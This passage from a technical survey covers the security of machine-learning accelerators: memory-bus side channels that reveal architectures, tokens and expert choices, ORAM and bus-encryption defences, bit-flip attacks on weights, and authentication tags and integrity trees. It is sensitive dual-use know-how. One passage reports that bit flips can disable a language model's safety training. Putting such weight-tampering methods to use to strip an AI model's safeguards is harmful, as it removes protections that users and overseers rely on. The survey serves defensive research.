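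The attack recovers each weight as a multiple of its filter's bias. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has 96 filters in its first layer with 363 weights each, so a complete attack would leave 96 unknown numbers instead of almost 35,000. But the attacker has to tell the writes of different filters apart. The input must also be able to take negative values, because a weight with the same sign as the bias has a negative threshold. If the input is an 8-bit image, the attacker can find the threshold only to within one brightness step. The method is easiest in the first layer, where the attacker sets the input directly. An accelerator can stop the attack by writing zeros like any other value, but that gives up the bandwidth savings.

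### Results on real networks

Weerasena and Mishra (2023) report in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* that Hua, Zhang and Suh's attack left six possible architectures for LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, and 24 for AlexNet. For SqueezeNet, which consists largely of repeated modules, nine remained if the attacker assumed that all the modules were alike. The AlexNet candidates were 46.5% to 58.8% accurate after training, so even a wrong choice would give the attacker a working network. Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on simulated traffic from four small networks and found one to eight candidates for each.

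All these results assume a very clean recording, in which every feature map and every weight crosses the bus. Hu and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for GPUs, because caches absorb part of the traffic and the software library may run the same type of layer in different ways, sometimes as several kernels. Their 2020 attack therefore begins by learning to recognise layers and works out exact sizes last.

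For each kernel, the researchers recorded how long it ran, how much it read and wrote, the ratio of its input to its output, and how far back in the sequence its inputs came from. A neural network of the kind used for speech recognition then translated the sequence of kernels into a sequence of layers. The researchers trained and validated it on 8,500 randomly generated networks. When the attack judged each kernel separately, it misidentified 30% of them on average. Context helps much because designers combine layers in fairly predictable ways, which a sequence model can learn.

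Hu and colleagues measure errors as the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace, divided by the true number of layers. The error rate was 4% for ResNet34, 7% for ResNet152 and 14% for a large NASNet, which has more complicated connections. To find out which layers feed which, the attack looks for addresses that one layer writes and a later one reads. It needs only some of these addresses, so it still works when the cache hides part of a feature map.

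They also tested whether the stolen architecture helps an attacker fool a ResNet18 into giving a particular wrong answer with slightly altered images. Images developed on copies of the extracted architecture succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% for images developed on unrelated architectures. Images developed on other members of the ResNet family reached 43%, so guessing the right family would already give an attacker a good part of the benefit. Because the measurements came from the performance counters of an Nvidia K40 GPU and not from a probe, the experiment shows what the traffic contains but not how hard it is to record.

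Weerasena and Mishra narrowed the candidates to the one correct architecture for each of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2. For AlexNet's second convolutional layer, nine combinations of filter width and number of filters fit the total number of weights. Counting the reads and writes in each of the first few clock cycles eliminated all but one. However, the researchers counted traffic on wires inside the accelerator, between its on-chip buffer and its arithmetic units, using a simulator and malicious circuits that they built into a programmable chip. An attacker confined to the memory bus cannot see these signals, so the 2018 figures are a better guide to what such an attacker can learn.

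### Tokens and experts in language models

In most of a language model, the addresses do not depend on what the user writes, because the accelerator reads the same matrices in the same order for every token. The two exceptions are the embedding table and the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, containing the numbers that the first layer uses to represent that token. If a row holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it is 8,192 bytes long, and the row for token 5,000 begins 40,960,000 bytes after the start of the table. Someone who sees a read at that address can identify the token without decrypting anything.

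This works only if the table is in DRAM that the observer can watch and the row is not already in the chip's cache. The observer must also know the table's location and the tokenizer, which converts text into token numbers. An observer who also uses the service could find the location by submitting known prompts. The accelerator may look up all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, in which case the observer learns the words but not their order. The model's answer should be easier to follow, since each new token becomes the input for the next step and the rows appear one at a time. When the accelerator serves many users at once, however, the observer sees their rows mixed together.

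The closest measurement is of the tokenizer, which usually runs on the CPU. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TDXRay that reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity, even though Intel TDX kept all the memory encrypted. A common type of tokenizer splits each word into characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces, looking up every possible pair in a table. The attacker sees which pairs the tokenizer looks up in each round and can infer each merge from the pairs looked up in the next round. The attacker can then replay the merges and recover the tokens.

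In TDXRay, a software attack, a hostile host blocks and unblocks memory pages and observes the cache to locate each access to within 64 bytes. A probe on the bus would miss every lookup served from the CPU's cache, so it would probably record much less unless the attacker also flushed the cache, as the WireTap researchers did.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part called the router decides which experts process each token. If the accelerator fetches only the weights of those experts, the addresses reveal which ones were chosen. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much someone could learn from these choices. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and selects 4 of 32 experts in each. That allows 35,960 combinations per layer. If the choices in different layers were independent, a few layers could in principle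 distinguish all 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary.

They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text and trained other networks to predict the text from the experts chosen for each token. A simple network given the choices for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens, and a transformer given the choices for 32 tokens together identified 91.2%. Replacing some of the choices with random ones reduced the accuracy but did not remove the leak. The experiment started from a complete list of the experts chosen for each token in every layer, not from recorded memory traffic.

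Obtaining the list of experts the model used is the hard part. *MoEcho* (2025) shows one way to do it on a CPU. An attacker on the same machine evicts the first page of every expert from memory, waits for the model to produce one token, and then times how long each page takes to load. The pages that load quickly belong to the experts the model just used.

How much the addresses on the memory bus reveal depends largely on how many tokens the accelerator processes together. For a single user, each step of the answer involves one token, and an observer sees exactly which experts that token uses. If 64 users share the accelerator and each token chooses 4 of 32 experts at random, the chance that no token uses a particular expert is (28/32)<sup>64</sup>, or about 0.02%. The accelerator therefore fetches almost every expert at every step, and the addresses reveal very little. With Kimi K3, which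 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, about 32% of the experts would remain unused in a batch of the same size, so the addresses would still carry some information about the batch as a whole.

Even the total number of tokens sent to each expert can reveal information about the input if all the tokens come from one user. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a protected system for analysing DNA, the computer that distributes the work has to know these totals. Using the totals for 1,024 tokens, a simple classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms the DNA came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding every expert in a layer to the same number of tokens reduced the accuracy to 8.9% but took 1.38 times the work. Removing the leak completely took 2.71 times the work.

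### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides access patterns by moving data to a new place whenever the chip uses it. It guarantees that any two equally long sequences of requests produce traffic that an observer cannot feasibly tell apart. This guarantee is mathematically proven and holds for any program the chip runs.

Path ORAM, a well-known version, arranges the memory as a binary tree. Each node holds a few encrypted blocks, some real and some dummies. The chip has a position map, which assigns every block to a random leaf of the tree, and a small on-chip store called the stash. A block is always either in the stash or somewhere on the path from the root to its leaf. To read or write a block, the chip

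1. looks up the block's leaf in the position map;
2. reads every node on the path from the root to that leaf;
3. uses the block and assigns it to a new random leaf;
4. encrypts the blocks again and writes as many as will fit back to the same path, with dummies in the empty places.

The observer sees the chip read and rewrite one random path. If the chip needs the same block again, it follows a new random path, so the two requests look unrelated. The encryption has to produce a new ciphertext on every write, because with AES-XTS, blocks that stayed in the same place would keep the same ciphertext and the observer could see which ones had moved.

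Oblivious RAM (ORAM) greatly increases memory traffic. For 16 GiB of memory divided into 64-byte blocks, or 2<sup>28</sup> blocks, the tree has about 28 levels. With four blocks per node, the chip reads 112 blocks and writes 112 for each block it needs. The position map alone would take up 940 MB, several times the on-chip memory of a Blackwell GPU, so the chip would have to put the map in a second, smaller ORAM. Hu and colleagues say that ORAM can increase memory traffic up to tenfold, presumably in designs that move much less data than this one. With a tenfold increase, a 27-billion-parameter model on Rubin would need about 25 milliseconds to read its weights for each token instead of 2.5.

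ORAM also leaves the number of requests and their timing visible. An observer could estimate how much data a network reads in total and perhaps notice where one layer sends requests faster than the next.

ORAM is much more practical for small tables, but the tree-based kind still slowed the tokenizer in *OTRO* by a factor of 19.3 and tripled the average time before the model's first token. Lee, Wang and colleagues therefore use an older design called square-root ORAM. It stores the blocks in a random order along with some dummies, and the chip reads each position at most once. If the chip needs a block again, it takes it from the stash, which holds the blocks it has already read, and reads a dummy instead. When the dummies run out, the chip has to reshuffle everything, which normally interrupts the program.

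The tokenizer never changes its tables, so *OTRO* can keep several shuffled copies and use one while it reshuffles another. *OTRO* also divides the prompt into chunks, so that the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next. With prompts of realistic length, most of the models tested took no longer to produce the first token than they would without protection. An observer can still see the length of the prompt.

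An embedding table is also read-only, so a similar method might work for it. With gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary and the 8,192-byte rows in the earlier example, each copy would occupy 1.6 GB. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and the accelerator reads its other matrices in a fixed order, so they do not need ORAM to protect the user's text.

### Cheaper disguises

Liu and colleagues try to hide only the boundaries between layers. Around each boundary, the chip shuffles the values stored at a small set of addresses, between 64 and 512 in their tests. In the simplest version, it reads all the addresses in order, encrypts the values, and writes to the addresses in order again, putting each value in a new place. The traffic looks the same for every arrangement, so an observer cannot follow a value from its old address to its new one. The design also randomises the layout of the whole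 memory once, before the network runs, and adds dummy requests inside each shuffled set.

With all three measures, memory traffic increased by 4% on average for sets of 64 addresses and 39% for sets of 512. Each doubling of the set multiplied the number of architectures an attacker would have to consider by roughly the same factor. However, the proof covers only the shuffle, and the number of candidate architectures comes from simulations of one modified attack on four small networks.

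The method looks weaker for large layers. The layer in the worked example writes 401,408 values, so an attacker who is unsure of each boundary by up to 512 requests still knows the output size to well within 1%. An attacker who tried only conventional shapes would probably still find the right one. Liu and colleagues present the fact that overhead does not grow with the network as an advantage, but this is partly because the shuffle hides a smaller share of larger layers.

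Dummy traffic alone does not seem to help much. When Hu and colleagues added random errors of up to 30% to their measurements, their attack's average error rate rose only from 8% to 16%. They suggest that fake read-after-write dependencies might work better, since these would create false connections between layers.

Two other designs disguise the network itself. DNNCloak splits layers and adds dummy requests so that the layer boundaries an attacker finds do not match the real ones. An attacker who steals a disguised architecture can still train it, and may get a network as good as the original. ObfuNAS therefore searches for changes that leave the network's output the same but make its architecture perform worse when trained from scratch. Experiments show that both designs make known attacks less successful, but they cannot rule out a better attack.

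### Encrypting the address bus

The processor can encrypt the addresses it sends if the memory chip can decrypt them. ObfusMem and InvisiMem, both from 2017, add cryptographic logic to the memory and encrypt the commands and addresses as well as the data. An observer then sees only random-looking messages. Message sizes and timing could still leak information, so InvisiMem sends messages at a constant rate, even when there is nothing to request.

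This has far less overhead than ORAM because the memory still performs only one access for each real request. The protection relies on the cipher and on the assumption that nobody can look inside the memory chip, whereas ORAM works even if the memory is compromised. The scheme also requires a new kind of memory that can establish shared keys with the processor.

Encryption between a processor and a trusted memory does not necessarily cover the addresses. *YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory that can decrypt data, compute on it and encrypt the results. Data on the bus is encrypted and authenticated, but an ordinary, untrusted memory controller still issues the commands, and these reveal which cryptographic operation the memory is performing. *YAVIN* therefore solves a different problem from ObfusMem and InvisiMem, although all three move the trust boundary into the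 memory.

### If the architecture is public

For an open model such as Qwen, the attack of 2018 reveals only what the attacker could download anyway. It can confirm which model a machine is running, but it can't distinguish two versions with the same architecture and different weights, because they produce the same addresses. *MGX* is therefore right to ignore this leak for models whose architecture is public. For a proprietary model, even rough figures may be valuable. The amount of data that the accelerator reads for each token gives a good estimate of how many weights the model uses, a number that companies often keep secret.

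The user's privacy depends on whether the traffic varies with the input. Lee, Ashok and colleagues note that accelerators generally follow a fixed schedule without conditional branches, so timing reveals only coarse information, such as how long a layer takes. When such an accelerator runs a dense image-recognition network, two scans of the same size produce the same sequence of requests, so an attacker cannot tell from the addresses whether a patient is healthy or sick.

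Optimisations that skip work can reveal something about the user, even to an attacker who already knows the network's architecture. Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, studied networks that skip unimportant computations for each input. The accelerator then reads different addresses for different images, and the researchers could infer the network's answer from the pattern. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar attack that uses only the running time of a network that skips multiplications by zero.

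Designers can avoid these leaks by doing the same work for every input, but they lose the savings from skipping work. This may be acceptable for a hospital that classifies scans. It is much harder for a large language model built as a mixture of experts, which is practical only because it skips most of its weights for each token. Running all 896 of Kimi K3's experts for every token, instead of 16, would mean reading 56 times as many expert weights. Serving many users in one batch hides some of the expert choices without adding work, but someone observing the machine when few requests are running may still see the choices for one person's tokens.

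## Integrity: detecting altered or relocated data

Encryption does not stop an adversary from changing data. The chip decrypts whatever arrives from memory, and its arithmetic units can use any result as weights or activations. An adversary on the bus can exploit this by sending data the chip never wrote (spoofing) or genuine data from a different address (splicing). An authentication tag can detect both, but it must be long enough, and the chip must respond sensibly when a check fails.

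### What altered ciphertext decrypts to

Counter mode encrypts data by XORing it with a pad, so flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips only the same bit of the plaintext, a property called malleability. Suppose an 8-bit weight has the value 5, or 00000101 in binary. In two's complement, the usual format for signed integers, the top bit counts as −128. An adversary who knows neither the key nor the original value can flip the top bit of the ciphertext, and the weight then decrypts to 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

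An adversary who knows the original value can choose the new one. To turn 5 into −5 (11111011), they flip the seven bits in which the two numbers differ. Every weight of an open model is public, so the adversary could in principle replace the whole model with another of the same shape. They could also draw any pattern into the black background of a medical scan, because they know its pixels are zero.

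AES-XTS gives the adversary less control. Changing any bit of a 16-byte encrypted block makes the whole block decrypt to noise, which scrambles sixteen 8-bit weights or eight 16-bit ones. A scrambled 8-bit weight still stays between −128 and 127, but BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in language models, can hold much larger values. Most weights are well below 1 in magnitude, but a random BF16 value has about a 46% chance of either having a magnitude of at least 1,024 or not being a valid number. More than 99% of scrambled blocks will contain at least one such value among their eight weights.

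De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that noise can also change a security setting on servers with Intel's TDX. They corrupted the encrypted record that holds a protected virtual machine's settings. The record decrypted to noise, so the bit that allows debugging was set half the time. When it was, the hypervisor could read the machine's memory in plaintext through the debugging interface. The researchers then restored the original ciphertext, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. Weak integrity protection can therefore compromise confidentiality too.

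### Moving valid data

An adversary can splice data by changing the address on its way to memory, without touching the data wires. Keysight (2025) describes a DDR4 interposer called Battering RAM, built for under $50, that grounds two address wires while the machine is running. Two different addresses then lead to the same DRAM cell. The processor checks for such duplicates only at startup. With the interposer, an attacker could read and write the memory of SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

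Both encryption modes mix in the address, so ciphertext moved to another address normally decrypts to noise. This keeps an adversary from swapping the weights of two layers, but the chip still computes with the noise. The address gives no protection if the adversary can get their own data encrypted for the victim's address under the same key. Server SGX makes this possible because it uses one key for all enclaves.

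### How few flips ruin a network

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, developed the standard method for finding the few bits that do the most damage. It targets quantised networks, which store each weight as a small integer. The attacker has a copy of the network with all its weights, and a few hundred sample inputs. They then repeat three steps:

1. They run the samples through the network and compute the gradient for every bit, which estimates how much the network's error would change if that bit changed.
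2. In each layer, they flip the bit with the largest gradient, measure the error and restore the bit.
3. They compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that caused the largest error.

The attacker does not need to know the correct answers for the samples, because the search uses the undamaged network's own outputs. On ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 93 million bits of weights, 13 flips reduced accuracy on the ImageNet test from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On four smaller networks with 8-bit weights, the number of flips needed ranged from 6 to 31, depending on the network and the samples.

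Floating-point weights are much more fragile. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight could ruin ResNet-18. The exponent sets a floating-point number's scale. In FP16, for example, flipping its top bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

Attackers can also target the compressed format used for networks with many zero weights. To save space, this format stores only the non-zero weights and a position for each. If a weight belongs to column 5 (0101) and an attacker flips the top bit of its position, the chip applies the weight to column 13 (1101) instead. This changes the network's connections without changing any weight's value, so a check for unusually large weights would not detect it. Lee, Ashok and colleagues report that flipping less than 0.00005% of the compressed data caused serious damage. The attacker had to know the architecture, the weights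 and the storage format.

### Language models

Recent experiments suggest that some large language models are more fragile than image networks, although researchers initially expected their far larger number of weights to make them more robust. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, for the single most damaging bit. They considered only flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so that it would not stand out or crash the program. Like the 2019 attack, the search needs all the weights and computes gradients.

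With BF16 weights, a single bit flip pushed every model below the accuracy of random guessing on two tests, one of general knowledge and one of judging whether a text is positive or negative. Accuracy fell to 0%, presumably because the models no longer produced valid answers. With 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three needed between three and seven. But quantised models usually keep a few small tensors in floating point, and one flip was always enough when the search included those. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on only 100 questions and reported the best of three runs, so these results show what a lucky or persistent attacker can achieve.

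Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested how reliably different search methods find such bits. They flipped each method's 64 most promising bits, one at a time, in three models with 8-bit weights. One measure of the damage is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The undamaged models had perplexities between 8 and 14. The table shows how many of the 64 bits raised perplexity to 1,000 or more for two of the methods, the 2019 search and the newer AttentionBreaker.

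| Model | 2019 search | AttentionBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 of 64 | 61 of 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 64 | 48 of 64 |

No single method worked well on all three models. Gemma was the hardest to damage, which agrees with Guo and colleagues, who needed five bit flips to damage their 8-bit Gemma model on one test and seven on the other. But every model had at least a few bits that could each ruin it if flipped alone.

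The attacker may not need the exact weights either. Wang and colleagues flipped bits at the same positions in image-and-text models that other developers had built from these three. Flipping all 64 AttentionBreaker bits from Llama-2 reduced the accuracy of models built from it by at least half, without a new search. A fine-tuned version of a public model may therefore be vulnerable even if its weights are secret. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes an attack that requires only the architecture.

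Random flips are much less effective in language models too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that flipping about three in every 10,000 bits at random in a small model, OPT-125M, raised perplexity above 100 in only 26 of 500 trials. An attacker who knows nothing about the model would therefore usually need a great many flips, unless the weights are in floating point.

Some attackers want a model that still works but behaves differently. According to *TFL* (2026), the PrisonBreak attack disabled a language model's safety training with fewer than 25 bit flips, and SilentStriker made a model give fluent but wrong answers. Such attacks may be worse for the user than a ruined model, which is easy to notice. They also require precise control over individual bits, which an adversary on the bus has when the data is encrypted in counter mode but not when it is encrypted with AES-XTS.

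### Who has flipped real bits

Rakin, Guo, Wang and their colleagues all changed the weights in software. A real attacker also needs a way to flip the chosen bits in memory, and researchers have mostly used Rowhammer. Only some cells in each DRAM chip are vulnerable, and each of those usually flips in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore checks every candidate bit against a map of the cells that can flip, and skips any bit that no cell fits.

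Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They found eight vulnerable bits in the parts of an NVIDIA A6000's GDDR6 memory that they tested. Two of these could line up with the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight. The researchers moved the network around in memory and tried again, up to 50 times, instead of searching for the best weight to attack. The accuracy of five image-recognition networks fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, and it took eight attempts on average to eliminate more than 99% of a network's accuracy. Flips in the less significant bits of a weight had almost no effect.

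The experiment required that the attacker share the GPU with the victim and that error-correcting code (ECC) be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory controller repair a single flipped bit, and turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100 with HBM2e memory, possibly because that memory has its own ECC. ECC was enough to stop the first GPU attacks because they produced only tens of flips per bank, but *GPUThor* has since used more intense access patterns to attack GPUs with ECC turned on.

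None of these experiments altered weights on a memory bus. Battering RAM and DDRop do attack the bus, but they redirect or suppress whole requests rather than flip chosen data bits. An interposer that could flip chosen bits would be more powerful than Rowhammer, because it could change any bit in either direction. The attacker would have to change a weight either once, as the chip writes it to memory, or on every read.

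### The authentication tag

For the authentication tag that the chip stores with the data, *MGX* uses the standard construction:

tag = *H*<sub>*k*</sub>(ciphertext, address || version number)

The function *H*<sub>*k*</sub> turns an input of any length into a short, random-looking number that nobody can compute without the secret key *k*. To check a tag, the chip uses the ciphertext it received, the address it requested and the expected version number.

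| Attack | What the adversary sends | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Altered ciphertext with the old tag | Ciphertext |
| Splicing | Ciphertext and tag from another address | Address |
| Replay | Earlier ciphertext and tag from the same address | Version number |

If the tag did not cover the address, an adversary could move a block of weights and its tag to another address, and the check would pass even though the weights would decrypt to noise. The version number helps only if the adversary cannot make the chip use an old one.

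Some designs leave the version number out of the tag. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues) computes an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes from only the data and address, and prevents replay by encrypting the tag differently each time it crosses the bus. Intel's tag covers the ciphertext, the address in the encrypted form that AES-XTS uses as a tweak, and a few status bits. Each virtual machine's key gives different tweaks, so the tag also detects ciphertext that comes from another virtual machine.

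### How long a tag has to be

An adversary without the key can still guess an *n*-bit tag, and each guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming that *H*<sub>*k*</sub> has no weaknesses. Only the chip has the key, so the adversary cannot test guesses on another computer and must put each one on the bus to see whether the chip accepts it. How long a successful guess takes depends on the length of the tag and on how soon the chip allows another attempt.

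| Tag length | Chance per guess | Time to try every tag, one guess per microsecond | Time to try every tag, one guess per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1 in 4 | 4 microseconds | 4 minutes |
| 28 bits | 1 in 268 million | 4.5 minutes | 510 years |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585,000 years | 35 trillion years |

A 64-bit tag is secure however the chip responds to a failed check. A 28-bit tag is secure only if each failure hinders the attacker, for example by forcing the machine to restart. Even then, an attacker who controls 10,000 machines and tries one guess per minute on each could make 268 million guesses in under three weeks. If the data is encrypted with AES-XTS, though, a successful forgery decrypts only to a block of random-looking data.

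Short tags take up less memory. Intel uses a 28-bit tag (its 2026 paper also gives 29 bits in places) so that it fits in the space server memory reserves for ECC. The tag then needs no extra memory or bandwidth, but it leaves less room for correcting ordinary errors, which makes the memory less reliable.

### Intel's two integrity modes

TDX can run with or without these tags. In the default mode, called logical integrity, each 64-byte line has an ownership bit that records whether a protected virtual machine wrote it. If the hypervisor tries to read such a line, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If the hypervisor overwrites the line, the bit changes and the virtual machine's next read fails. This works against software, which has to go through the memory controller, but someone on the bus can change the data without changing the bit.

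The other mode, cryptographic integrity, keeps the ownership bit and adds the 28-bit tag. Intel rates the two modes as follows.

| Threat | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alters data | Protected | Protected, including better protection from Rowhammer |
| Someone on the bus alters data | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Someone on the bus replays data | Not protected | Not protected |

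The only physical attack Intel mentions protecting against is tampering between virtual machines without replay. The DDRop attack replays data by suppressing writes, so the chip reads old data with a valid tag. This eventually lets the attacker write to memory that only Intel's firmware should control. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, stops the attacker from corrupting another customer's virtual machine because the keys differ. But the attacker can still start their own virtual machine with a back door and change the record of its contents, which is encrypted under their own key. Attestation then reports that the machine is running genuine software, so this mode does not protect a customer who relies on the report.

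### Cheaper checksums

Computing a cryptographic tag for all the data that an accelerator reads takes a lot of hardware, and several researchers have proposed simpler checks for weights. Lee, Ashok and colleagues describe four:

- a stored sum of the weights in each row;
- a parity bit in place of the least significant bit of each weight, which shows whether the number of ones among the other bits is odd or even;
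- RADAR, which stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights;
- a parity bit that the chip encrypts together with the weight.

The parity bit takes no extra memory and hardly affects accuracy with 8-bit weights, but it would use up a quarter of a 4-bit weight.

These checks can work well against an attacker who does not know about them. If each flip has a 1 in 4 chance of passing a 2-bit checksum, and the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18 are all in different groups, the chance that the checksums miss all of them is about 1 in 67 million. A language model that breaks after one flip gets much less protection, since the checksum would miss that flip a quarter of the time.

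An attacker who knows the scheme can often avoid detection. Flipping the top bit of 5 gives −123, which lowers the row's sum by 128. Flipping the top bit of −3 in the same row gives 125, which raises the sum back to its original value. A parity check misses any two flips in the same weight. None of these checksums includes an address, so an attacker can also move a group of weights together with its checksum. An attacker can get past ECC too, because the method for computing it is public and anyone on the bus can attach a correct code to altered data.

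Encrypting the parity bit hides it from the attacker, but the benefit depends on the encryption mode. With AES-XTS, an altered block decrypts to sixteen random 8-bit weights, and there is only a 1 in 65,536 chance that all sixteen parity bits are correct. In counter mode, an attacker who flips two bits in the same weight still passes the parity check every time, because flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit of the plaintext. Encrypting parity therefore adds almost no protection to an accelerator that uses counter mode for speed.

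Checksums are a reasonable defence against Rowhammer attackers, who can flip only a few bits and may be unable to reach the ones they need. Checksums are a poor defence against an adversary on the bus, and they protect only the weights, not the user's data. Lee, Ashok and colleagues note that such defences generally have experimental support but no proof of security.

### When a check fails

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out that when a check fails, the processor cannot distinguish a bit flip in memory from one on the bus, or either of them from a replay. The cause may not be an attack. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes a fault in the first generations of TDX hardware, where writing to part of a protected line silently marks the line as corrupt, and the next read raises an error. ECC should therefore repair ordinary memory faults before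 the chip checks the tag.

The most important rule is that no result may leave the chip until the data behind it has passed the integrity check. An accelerator can start multiplying before the check is complete, but it has to discard the result if the check fails. Otherwise an attacker could learn from the errors. Lee, Ashok and colleagues describe an attack in which an adversary who knew the architecture recovered a network's weights by comparing its normal outputs with those it produced after physical faults in the chip. Flipping bits on the bus could have the same effect.

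Intel's processors replace the data with a fixed pattern and mark it as poisoned, so that software cannot use it by accident. If a program reads the poisoned data, the processor raises an error, and the software may be able to handle it by stopping only the affected virtual machine. If Intel's TDX firmware reads the poisoned data, TDX shuts down.

An accelerator could often recover with less disruption by reloading the damaged weights from an authenticated copy, or by recomputing a feature map from the last layer whose data passed the check. But each retry gives an attacker another chance to guess a valid tag, so a chip with short tags should allow very few retries before erasing its keys and requiring a restart.

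## Freshness: detecting old data that is still valid

A valid authentication tag shows that the chip once wrote this data to this address, but not that the data is the latest version. In a replay attack, an adversary records a block together with its tag and puts both back after the chip has overwritten them. The usual defence is an integrity tree, which lets the chip check a large memory against a few numbers stored on the die. Trees slow down large memories, so current server TEEs omit them, and two recent attacks, Battering RAM and DDRop, exploit the missing freshness check.

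### How old data passes the checks

Suppose an accelerator writes part of patient A's feature map to memory and later overwrites it with part of patient B's. The accelerator encrypts the data in counter mode and stores the version number in DRAM, next to the ciphertext and the tag.

| Event | Ciphertext | Tag | Version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip writes patient A's data | *c* | *m* | 7 |
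| The chip writes patient B's data | *c*′ | *m*′ | 8 |
| The adversary restores the old contents | *c* | *m* | 7 |

When the chip next reads the block, it computes a tag from *c*, the address and version number 7. The result is *m*, so the check passes, and decrypting with version number 7 gives patient A's data. AES-XTS has no version number, so the adversary has less to restore.

The adversary needs no key to replay old data. However, Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues point out that the adversary must return the old data and its old tag together, and to the same address, because any other combination fails the check. The adversary therefore has to track exactly what each address held and when.

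An interposer can answer a read with recorded data, or suppress a write so that the old contents stay in DRAM. An attacker could also unplug a memory module and put it back later, before its contents fade. Rowhammer is practically useless for replay because it flips too few bits. A 64-byte block and its 8-byte tag contain 576 bits, and an attacker would have to flip about half of them to restore an old version, since two unrelated ciphertexts differ in about half their bits. The Rowhammer attacks known to Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues flipped fewer than 10 bits per line.

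### Why the version numbers need protection too

If the chip kept every version number on the die, it would check the old tag in the example against number 8, and the tag would not match. But the numbers take up too much space. Client SGX used a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which according to *MGX* adds 11% to both storage and memory traffic. With numbers that size, 16 GB of memory would need 1.75 GB of version numbers, about nine times what a Blackwell GPU can hold on the chip.

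A general-purpose processor therefore stores the version numbers in DRAM, where an adversary can replay them as well. Adding a tag to the version numbers does not prevent this, because old numbers replayed with their old tag would still pass the check. But the version numbers take up much less space than the data, so the designer can give each group of them its own version number, and repeat this until the last set of numbers fits on the chip.

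### How an integrity tree works

Eight 56-bit version numbers fill 56 bytes, so they fit in one 64-byte line with 8 bytes left for a tag. Such a line is a node of the tree. Nodes at level 1 contain the version numbers of data blocks, nodes at level 2 contain the version numbers of level-1 nodes, and so on. Each node's tag is

node tag = *H*<sub>*k*</sub>(the eight numbers, node address || node version number)

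and the node's version number is in its parent, one level up. The top node, called the root, stays on the chip, where the adversary cannot change it.

To read a block of data, the chip

1. fetches the block, its tag and every node on the path from the block to the root;
2. uses the number in the root to check the node below it, then the number in that node to check the next, down to level 1;
3. takes the block's version number from the level-1 node, checks the data's tag and decrypts the data.

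The hardware can compute the tags in parallel, but it must not release any result until all of them match.

To write a block, the chip

1. fetches and checks the same path;
2. raises the block's version number and the version number of every node on the path, including the one in the root;
3. encrypts the data with the new version number and computes its tag;
4. computes new tags for the nodes and writes everything to memory.

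Without the check in the first step, an adversary could restore an old node just before the write. The chip would then count up from an old version number, reuse a pad, and give the result a valid new tag.

A small tree with two levels of nodes in DRAM shows why replaying more of the memory does not help an attacker. Suppose the chip overwrites one block.

| Version number | Where the chip keeps it | Before the write | After the write |
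|---|---|---|---|
| Of the data block | Level-1 node, in DRAM | 7 | 8 |
| Of the level-1 node | Level-2 node, in DRAM | 41 | 42 |
| Of the level-2 node | Root, on the chip | 300 | 301 |

If the adversary restores only the old data and its tag, the tag does not match version number 8. If they also restore the old level-1 node, the data's tag matches, but the node's tag does not, because the chip computed it with 41 and now checks it with 42. If they restore the old level-2 node too, the mismatch moves up to the root, where the chip computed the old tag with 300 and now checks it with 301. The adversary would also have to change that last number, which is inside the processor.

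Some designs build the tree over the data's tags instead of the version numbers. This works without counter mode, but updates are slower because each node contains a result computed from the node below, so the chip has to finish one level before starting the next. With version numbers, the chip knows all the new values at once. The most efficient trees therefore depend on the version numbers that counter mode already uses, and Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues note that these designs are incompatible with AES-XTS.

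### What the tree costs

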